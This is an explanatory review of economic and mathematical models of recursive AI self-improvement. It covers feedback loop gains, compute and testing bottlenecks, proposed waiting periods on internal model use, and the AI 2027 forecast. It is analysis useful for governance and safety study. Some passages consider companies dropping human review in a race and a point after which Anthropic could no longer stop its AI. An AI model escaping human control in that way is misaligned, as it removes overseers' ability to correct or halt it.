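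*1 + 0.59 + 0.35 + 0.21 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4*

This calculation isn't in the paper, and it applies only to the simple long-run version of the model, in which the elasticities stay constant and the feedback has had time to work. In that version, feedback multiplies the growth from outside inputs by 2.4. For example, if a company's growing research staff alone would have raised efficiency by 30 percent a year, feedback would raise that to about 70 percent. But if the company stopped adding outside inputs, the growth rate would fall.

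A company could therefore double its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic did, with a loop gain of only 0.5. The clearest test would be to hold the number of researchers and chips fixed and see whether progress sped up or slowed down. AI companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup, but Anthropic's resources weren't fixed. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that spending on compute seems to drive Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than the models' capabilities.

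The multiplier also becomes very sensitive to the loop gain as the gain approaches one. It is 2 at a gain of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A modest improvement in AI's usefulness to researchers could therefore greatly speed up progress well before it became self-sustaining.

Chips and staff depend partly on AI progress itself, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to include these feedback loops, which can push the total above one even when the loop through algorithms is below one. They leave the extra loops out of the calibration because these work more slowly and would require estimates of five more elasticities. They also cite limits on how fast money can turn into compute. In the first three months of 2026, for instance, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects.

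### How uncertain the three terms are

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper also appeared seven weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so it doesn't account for the faster progress METR found.

Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates for the inputs. The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the loop gain. The paper doesn't include these calculations.

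| Change to the calibration | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year (estimate for small models) | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold a year (estimate for the largest models) | 0.49 |
| 10-fold a year (estimate for the whole process of building a model) | 1.23 |
| AI makes staff 1.4 times as productive, not 4 times | 0.14 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive | 0.29 |

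The calibration can't establish whether the loop gain is above or below one, because using a published estimate for a single input can change the answer. But the tenfold figure probably overstates the case for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calibration implies.

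The fourfold gain in productivity is the weakest number. It comes from employees' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers, which also relied on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Labor is only part of research effort. The fourfold figure is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models.

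Averaging over 16 points could bias the result the other way, because the later points probably helped researchers more than the earlier ones, when AI could barely write code and was almost useless to them. If the gain per point had risen in a straight line from zero and averaged 9 percent, it would have reached 18 percent by the end, which is above the threshold. If productivity had doubled instead of quadrupled, the same calculation would give just under 9 percent. There is some evidence that AI is becoming more useful for research decisions as well as for code. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in a research project, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

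How much companies spend on AI researchers provides a partial check on these self-reports. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. The input here is the computing power that runs AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. To reach the threshold, a company would therefore have to spend

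*0.15 ÷ 0.30 = half*

of its research budget on running AI researchers, or all of it if the lower estimate is right. Companies don't publish this share, but the paper considers it likely to be low still. This is a good argument that the loop gain is below one, although the exchange rate between smarter models and more copies comes from a 2023 study and could have changed a lot.

Even the 6.5, which the paper calls its best-measured term, depends on the assumption that better algorithms are a perfect substitute for more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be useless until a company has enough compute to use them. In an extreme case, an AI system might invent a much better training method but gain nothing from it until someone builds a bigger data center.

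Cunningham and colleagues have a good answer to this. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or an AI working on itself, would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do. We can't tell from the historical record how many such methods exist.

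### Why other estimates differ

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a loop gain of about 0.1 to 0.2. A gain of 0.59 would need to rise only 1.7-fold.

The disagreement may be mostly about inputs. Naam's chart links to a paper from the Elasticity Institute, the group all nine economists belong to. Their model gives a loop gain of 0.14 with the lowest figure from METR's survey, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if companies spend a tenth of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Naam may have reached his estimate differently, but skeptical and fairly ordinary assumptions can produce it.

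In a later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running many agents in parallel solves more problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. If he is right, a company can't make up for a weak feedback loop just by running more copies. He says in both posts that better data could change his mind.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated an economic model of self-improvement. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last even though progress has accelerated. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas get harder to find whenever *d* is below one, and an explosion then depends on whether help from AI compensates for this.

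The same point applies to earlier studies by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), which examined the historical returns to research on software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues summarize these studies as finding that improvements in algorithms don't make further improvements easy enough to sustain acceleration without additional feedback. The historical data come mostly from a period when people did the research, so they are limited evidence of how much feedback AI provides.

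Eth and Davidson focused mainly on what happens after AI has automated AI research, and argued that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles whenever efficiency does, so the loop gain equals the return to R&D. With Cunningham and colleagues' value for that return, the loop gain would be exactly one. It would be higher if the AI researchers also became smarter, and lower if they had to wait for experiments on a fixed number of chips.

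Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly close result with a more detailed model. In this model, more capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI gets more done with the same compute on tasks it has already taken over. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, and neither can replace the other. It wouldn't be enough to have a system that could do every research task but was too expensive to run in large numbers, or a very cheap one that could do only half the tasks.

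Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough to sustain the feedback, but that efficiency is at the borderline. He ran many simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of them. That figure depends on the model and the assumed ranges, so it isn't quite the same as a 49 percent chance that it will happen. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

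Tadepalli's 49 percent is compatible with a loop gain of 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been while people direct most of the research. Tadepalli allows AI to take over more tasks as it improves, which makes the feedback stronger later. Someone could believe the loop gain is only 0.2 today and still expect it to exceed one after full automation. Naam rejects that expectation because he thinks diminishing returns would remain even if autonomous AI did all the research and coding.

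### Growth spurts

An acceleration could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they show how this leads to a temporary "growth spurt".

Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI doubles the efficiency of that process every year, overall efficiency rises by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 11 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth. The gains shrink because the process AI can't improve takes up a growing share of the compute. By the fourth year it uses almost all of it, and overall efficiency never quite doubles. This is Amdahl's law again, and it means feedback strong enough to accelerate one part of AI research may not accelerate the whole for long.

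A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve, as when a kernel approaches the chip's maximum speed. The spurt resumes only if AI learns to improve the new bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model architectures.

Some evidence suggests that agents run out of easy improvements. In July 2026, Cunningham and other METR researchers measured how much agents could speed up nanoGPT training with increasing budgets. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People continued to find improvements at an estimated labor cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on a problem that many people had already worked on, so a new problem might have offered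 easier gains. But the results support what Cunningham calls an apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle to find harder ones.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic and thinks enormous persistence could uncover many easy gains in AI research. Smith reports his argument that AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. This is plausible, but unlike checking a proof, testing an idea in AI research often requires training a large model.

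### Narrow and broad capability

The calibration treats capability as a single number, but a model can become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Of the two, only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. That acceleration could in principle sustain itself at an AI company whose models remained mediocre at running a business or treating patients.

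Broad capability will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep making models better at these other tasks. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then 6, then 3, but each doubling adds only half as much broad capability as the one before. Broad capability would then grow by a constant number of points per year, even as algorithmic efficiency improved faster and faster.

A shortage of training data is one reason the feedback could weaken. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate many math problems, keep those whose answers check out, and use them to train the next model. A similar method works for code. This is much harder for a task like negotiating a contract, where no program can test whether the result was good and the consequences may take years to appear. For such tasks, a model might need far more examples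 from people, or a new way of learning from fewer.

The separation probably wouldn't be complete. Many tasks outside AI research, including much of mathematics and ordinary programming, also have answers that are easy to check, so a "narrow" acceleration could still have large effects on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from very little data, or keep learning while people use them, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. They still think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

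METR's result for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so the acceleration may be narrow. The feedback loop through algorithms could be strong on the parts of research that AI can test and weak on the parts that still need human judgment. If so, the acceleration might be another temporary growth spurt.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

A physics-style model leads to a very similar condition. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number", much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

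*reproduction number = strength of feedback × share that gets through ÷ rate at which research gets harder*

The strength of feedback is how much a better AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The share that gets through is below one because some AI-written work fails testing, waits for human review or never gets into the next model. A small improvement leads to larger and larger ones in later rounds if the reproduction number is above one, and to smaller and smaller ones if it is below one.

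Burtsev's model makes the growth spurt more explicit, because research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of current methods. On a scale from 0 (today's capability) to 1 (that limit), he places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence at important tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), or much better performance on the same tasks, at 0.8. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI in 24 years, a figure he chose to match a survey of experts. The table shows what happens as he strengthens the feedback. The peak values follow from his formula.

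| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says no direct estimates exist for the strength of feedback or for how quickly research gets harder, and he picked values to produce different kinds of growth, not to make forecasts. But the table shows that it matters little whether the number is just above or just below one. In the second row it never gets near one, and ASI still arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. In the third row it barely exceeds one and falls back well before AGI, yet the wait between AGI and ASI shrinks from 72 years to 12.

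People might not notice when the number passes one. Just above one, improvements grow so slowly from one round to the next that the result looks like ordinary progress. A company with a lot of money and staff can also improve its models quickly with hardly any feedback. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring whether each gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round, as well as how steeply benchmark scores are rising.

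His model also allows improvements to spread between companies through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4. The reproduction number for the pair is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so progress can amplify itself across the two companies even though it could not within either one alone. Hanson's view that many firms build on each other's small innovations is therefore compatible with self-sustaining acceleration. A company could also measure a reproduction number below one from its internal records while the number for the whole industry was already above one.

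The speed of amplification also depends on how long each development cycle lasts. In Burtsev's model, hiring more researchers can't make a small improvement grow by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 2, an improvement would take at least six months to double with six-month cycles, and at least two years with two-year cycles.

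## How short one round of improvement can become

In the equations economists use for AI progress, capability becomes infinite by a definite date when the loop gain is above one, because each small improvement immediately starts helping with the next. A real company has to train a better model before that model can help, which usually takes months. Ord shows that if a round of improvement has any minimum length, however short, capability never becomes infinite. It can still grow extremely fast, so the length of that minimum matters a lot.

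### Ord's condition for infinite growth

Suppose each round takes six months and adds the square of the system's current capability. A system that starts at 1 goes to 1 + 1 = 2, then to 2 + 4 = 6, then to 42 and 1,806. The matching continuous equation is

*dA/dt = A²*

where *A* is capability and *t* counts six-month periods. This equation reaches infinity after only six months, when the system that improves in rounds has just doubled. That system also grows enormously, but its capability is finite at every date.

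A curve that goes to infinity at a definite date has a vertical asymptote. Ord proves that a system improving in rounds has one exactly when two things are true:

1. The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total (the Zeno condition).
2. The gains from the rounds add up to infinity (the boundlessness condition).

Take rounds that last 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, halving each time. Together they last

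*6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months*

so infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If every round adds the same amount, capability is infinite by month 12. The gains can even shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one, because those fractions also add up to infinity. But if the gains halve each time, as with the machines that were 10, 5 and 2.5 percent better than their designers, infinitely many rounds still produce an improvement of only about 21 percent.

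Rounds can keep getting shorter without capability ever becoming infinite. If each round lasts six months divided by its number, the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. After about four and a half years, a round would take only an hour, but capability would still be finite then and at every later date.

Now suppose that each round takes half as long as the one before, but never less than a month. The first three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. The table shows how many times better the system gets if every round improves it by 50 percent.

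| Time since the start | Rounds always take 6 months | Rounds halve, down to 1 month | Rounds halve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.3 | 5.1 | Infinite |
| 24 months | 5.1 | 657 | – |
| 36 months | 11.4 | About 85,000 | – |

With the one-month minimum, growth is faster than exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter. Once they reach one month, growth is exponential, at about 130-fold per year. If each round added a fixed amount instead of 50 percent, growth would become linear at that point.

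Ord thinks AI could plausibly follow a path like the one in the middle column. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, and become exponential again at a much faster pace. Eventually it would level off as improvements ran out.

He also points to growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, as in the system that adds its own square. In continuous equations, such growth requires a very particular formula. In a system with rounds of fixed length, it happens whenever doubling capability more than doubles the next gain. Rising growth rates therefore don't show that an asymptote is coming. A system that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could continue this pattern forever without reaching infinity.

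Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable, so ruling that out is less reassuring than it may sound. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

The result is more useful as a guide to what to measure. A company's models might double in ability faster and faster because each round of improvement achieves more or because the rounds are getting shorter, but only shorter rounds can lead to an asymptote. Ord suggests AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and for later training on tasks that a program can grade.

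A measure of AI progress could reach infinity in finite time without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves a bit like this. An infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's tests.

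### Training runs and chip supply

Some rounds are already very short. In Ord's examples, redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the technology that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. This fits the experiments with self-editing scaffolds, in which the underlying model never changed. The slower steps therefore probably determine how short a useful round can get.

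Suppose a four-month round consists of five weeks of design and coding, four weeks of experiments, six weeks of training, and two weeks of testing and review. If AI did the design and coding instantly, the round would still take 12 weeks. To get it down to two weeks, the remaining steps would have to become six times as fast on average.

If training algorithms became three times as efficient, the six-week training run would take two weeks, but the resulting model would be no more capable than the previous one. The company could instead train for six weeks again and get a model that scores about 7 points higher on the ECI. A shorter round therefore usually means a smaller gain. So far, companies have kept making their training runs larger.

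If each AI system made its successor's training a little faster, the rounds could in principle keep getting shorter. Ord takes this idea from Eth and Davidson, but he expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. A company could also avoid pretraining by improving a model it already has. Those rounds would be shorter, but the improvements may run out sooner.

The talk summary *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* is more optimistic about speed. It considers the need to retrain models from scratch, expensive experiments and diminishing returns, and concludes that no single bottleneck is decisive. Once AI can fully automate AI R&D, progress from everything except additional compute might still become about ten times faster. This is a guess, and several bottlenecks could together slow an acceleration a lot even if each is too weak to stop it.

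New chips take longer to produce than new algorithms. AI could quickly improve a chip's design, but companies would still have to manufacture and install the chips, and a new manufacturing process takes much longer to develop. A take-off lasting a few months would therefore have to rely mostly on chips that companies already had or had ordered, divided between training, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list each of these uses as a possible bottleneck, along with human labor. Too few chips for any of these uses, or too little human labor, could reduce how much a more capable model helps to improve algorithms.

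Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the true chance could be well below that.

### Testing, data and human review

More chips speed up a test made of thousands of separate questions, but they help much less in testing how an agent behaves after working alone for three weeks. The blogger annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, argues that as models become more capable, their problems get harder to find in a short test, including problems that involve large groups of agents, long tasks and memory. Testing could therefore take longer even as the other steps get faster.

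Some training data also arrives slowly. Transformer notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. A model learning to manage a farm can't get data from a thousand harvests that quickly unless somebody builds a simulation good enough to replace real ones.

Human review is different because a company can drop it. If people spend a week checking each new model before it helps build the next, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year. A company in a close race might let AI do the checking instead, which would immediately shorten its rounds. Human review therefore becomes a less reliable limit on speed as competition intensifies.

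### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Even if AI could supply millions of researchers, the number of chips available for experiments might still limit how quickly they made progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute in research.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily companies can replace researchers' labor with compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above one, labor and compute are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below one, they are complements, and at zero, a company needs them in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers.

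The table shows how total research effort changes if a company adds researchers but no compute. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula and assumes the two inputs start out equally important. The numbers are only examples.

| Researchers, including AI | Effort if elasticity is 0.5 | Effort if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 times | 30 times |
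| 1,000 times as many | Just under 2 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers the company adds. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one and compute stays fixed, an explosion could happen only if each discovery made later ones much easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could already have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is possible, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

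They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. For wages they used financial statements where they could, and otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They analyzed the data in two ways:

- In the baseline version, what matters is the total amount of research compute. The elasticity comes out at 2.58, so labor and compute are good substitutes.
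- In the "frontier experiments" version, what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The elasticity comes out at −0.10, which the model doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More researchers would then achieve nothing without more experiments.

Both versions start with wages becoming a smaller share of research spending. If compute is the input that matters, companies were switching to it as it became much cheaper relative to wages. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If these experiments are the input that matters, companies were spending a larger share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

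It is hard to say which version is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that the baseline has better data. But if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The most serious weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed the same. Once their second version adjusts for training compute, only headcount varies on one side of the equation, so that version contains very little information about experiments. They partly acknowledge this, warning that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

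The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Neither estimate is a strong reason to change one's mind about whether compute is a bottleneck, though the paper shows how much depends on the answer.

### Fewer and smaller experiments

One reply is that better researchers need less compute. They can choose experiments more carefully, notice a mistake before it wastes a week, or test an idea on a small model to predict its effect on a large one.

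If a training run takes 90 days on all of a company's chips, an experiment a tenth the size takes nine days on the same chips, and one a thousandth the size takes about two hours. A company that can trust the smallest experiments might therefore choose its next training method in days instead of months.

Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their frontier-experiments version. If a company can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. But Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to extrapolate stays constant. If AI kept getting better at it, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments, and the finding that labor can't replace chips would matter much less.

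Some evidence supports this reply. Karpathy's agent found changes on a small model that also helped a larger one, and Mythos Preview often chose better next steps than human researchers. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drew conclusions from experiments that were too small. A researcher who is bad at judging which small experiments to trust will later waste compute on larger ones.

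A more basic reason for doubt is that Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. Suppose a method saves 2 percent of the compute in a small run and 50 percent in a full-sized one. Random differences between small runs could easily hide the 2 percent saving, and an AI researcher would probably discard the method. The company would need a much larger experiment to discover the method's real value, so the round couldn't be much shorter than that experiment.

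A smarter researcher might predict from theory which methods will improve with size. Researchers could also test several ideas in one large run, although they might not be able to tell which one helped. It is therefore still unclear how far AI can reduce the need for large experiments, but this probably affects the minimum length of a round more than AI's coding speed does.

### Anthropic's waiting period

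Governments and companies can also deliberately set a minimum length for each round. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation on frontier AI. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. But he rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

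The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the limit Amodei recommends is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by then. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic says the delay freed staff for security work and helped it fix over 18,000 security issues.

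Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost mostly hostile to the plan, adds that safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait.

The effect of a wait depends on how long each round already takes. The table is based on the assumption that nothing useful happens during the wait, with four months taken as 122 days.

| Wait | Four-month round becomes | Rounds per year | Two-week round becomes | Rounds per year |
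|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 days | 3.0 | 14 days | 26 |
| 14 days | 136 days | 2.7 | 28 days | 13 |
| 60 days | 182 days | 2.0 | 74 days | 4.9 |
| 90 days | 212 days | 1.7 | 104 days | 3.5 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the pace by about a tenth if rounds take four months and by half if they take two weeks. The 90-day wait reduces the pace of two-week rounds by almost seven eighths. If each two-week round made a system 10 percent better, the system would be 12 times as good after a year with no wait, 3.5 times as good with the 14-day wait and 1.4 times as good with the 90-day wait. Ord's theorem implies that any fixed wait applied to every round would also rule out a vertical asymptote.

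The table overstates the effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If AI's usefulness to researchers doubles every four months, a model that is 14 days out of date is about 8 percent less useful, and one that is 60 days out of date is 29 percent less useful. If its usefulness would otherwise double every two weeks, a model that is 14 days out of date is only half as useful. The wait therefore has little effect now but would have a much larger one during a fast take-off. This is roughly what Amodei wants from the wait, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor.

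### Objections to the waiting period

Two posts use a take-off model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), who works on the model, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He says his figures are very uncertain. Because both posts rely on the same model, they support each other less than two independent estimates would.

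Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He expects the six-week pretraining delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although this is probably a slight underestimate. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, but its researchers can keep developing better methods in the meantime and use them all when training starts.

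In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates that if Anthropic can no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by only 84 days. He considers this optimistic because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. Amodei could answer that a company that slows down alone may just hand its lead to a less careful one, which is an argument for a law but doesn't make 14 days long enough.

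A legal wait would also need rules about which models it covers and when it starts. If it covered only large improvements, a company could release many small ones to its researchers without waiting. In annawang's version, the wait would cover any saved version of a model that is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. It would start when the developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights, and would last 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90. The company could keep training the next version during the wait, partly because better algorithms would accumulate during a pause in training and allow a larger jump later.

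In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. He estimates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 AECI points ahead of its public ones, on average, between late February and late September 2026. His rule would be easier for outsiders to check. But Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, so the rule would currently keep its newest models out of its research. It could also push a company to release a model before it was safe.

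Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to regulation itself. He argues that Amodei's plan relies on a regulator nobody has made trustworthy, and that the rules would favor companies that can afford many lawyers. Freedom Bunker also reports complaints that Google isn't slowing down, having released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A company can release several models from the same generation, so those releases don't show that Google completes a round of self-improvement every week or two.

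A more common worry is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. Slower American research would give them less to copy, so it would partly delay them too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated AI research would remove a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The United States could therefore probably wait 60 to 90 days and stay ahead. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, which is much longer than the lead, so he wants an agreement with China.

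## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics, checked against events

The best-known forecast of a fast take-off is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and develops artificial superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many of its predictions have dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the scenario with events.

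### From automated coding to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the take-off into four milestones. For each one, it estimates how long people working without AI would need to reach the next milestone, and how much faster software progress (better algorithms and data) would be with AI. Both estimates assume no growth in training compute.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Date in the scenario |
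|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best human researcher's work | 25 times | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any human | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any human | 2,000 times | – | December 2027 |

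A superhuman coder also has to be fast and use little compute. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers on 5 percent of its compute, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder.

The scenario fits 118 years of human research into less than one year because the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose it rises from *a* to *b* by a constant percentage for each year's worth of progress. A gap that would take people *H* years then takes

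*(H ÷ a) × (1 − a ÷ b) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)*

years. For the 19-year gap, this is (19 ÷ 25) × 0.9 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.3 years. The three gaps together take about ten months, close to the results of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. If the speed-up instead stopped at 25, the take-off would last about five years.

The scenario is somewhat faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they expected superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to after 2100.

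### Which steps extrapolate and which rest on judgment

AI 2027's date for the superhuman coder is based partly on METR's time horizon data, whose trend Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended in *Timelines Forecast*. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success, and they estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

They still had to judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. They also had to judge whether the doublings would get faster even without help from AI. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before.

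The table shows when the horizon would be long enough under each assumption. It leaves out any speed-up from AI and the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap.

| Horizon needed | Doublings always take 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This is Ord's Zeno condition again. If the doublings speed up this way, the required horizon matters much less, but the data from early 2025 couldn't establish that they would.

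A second method extrapolated scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added guesses about how long it would take to close the remaining gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug in the code for this method. The bug had overstated how much AI would help along the way and moved the median forecast by about nine months.

The take-off forecast rests almost entirely on judgment. To get the fivefold speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast but researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They then multiplied several guesses, such as a factor of 1.5 to 3 for giving the most important project more of the chips and a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments.

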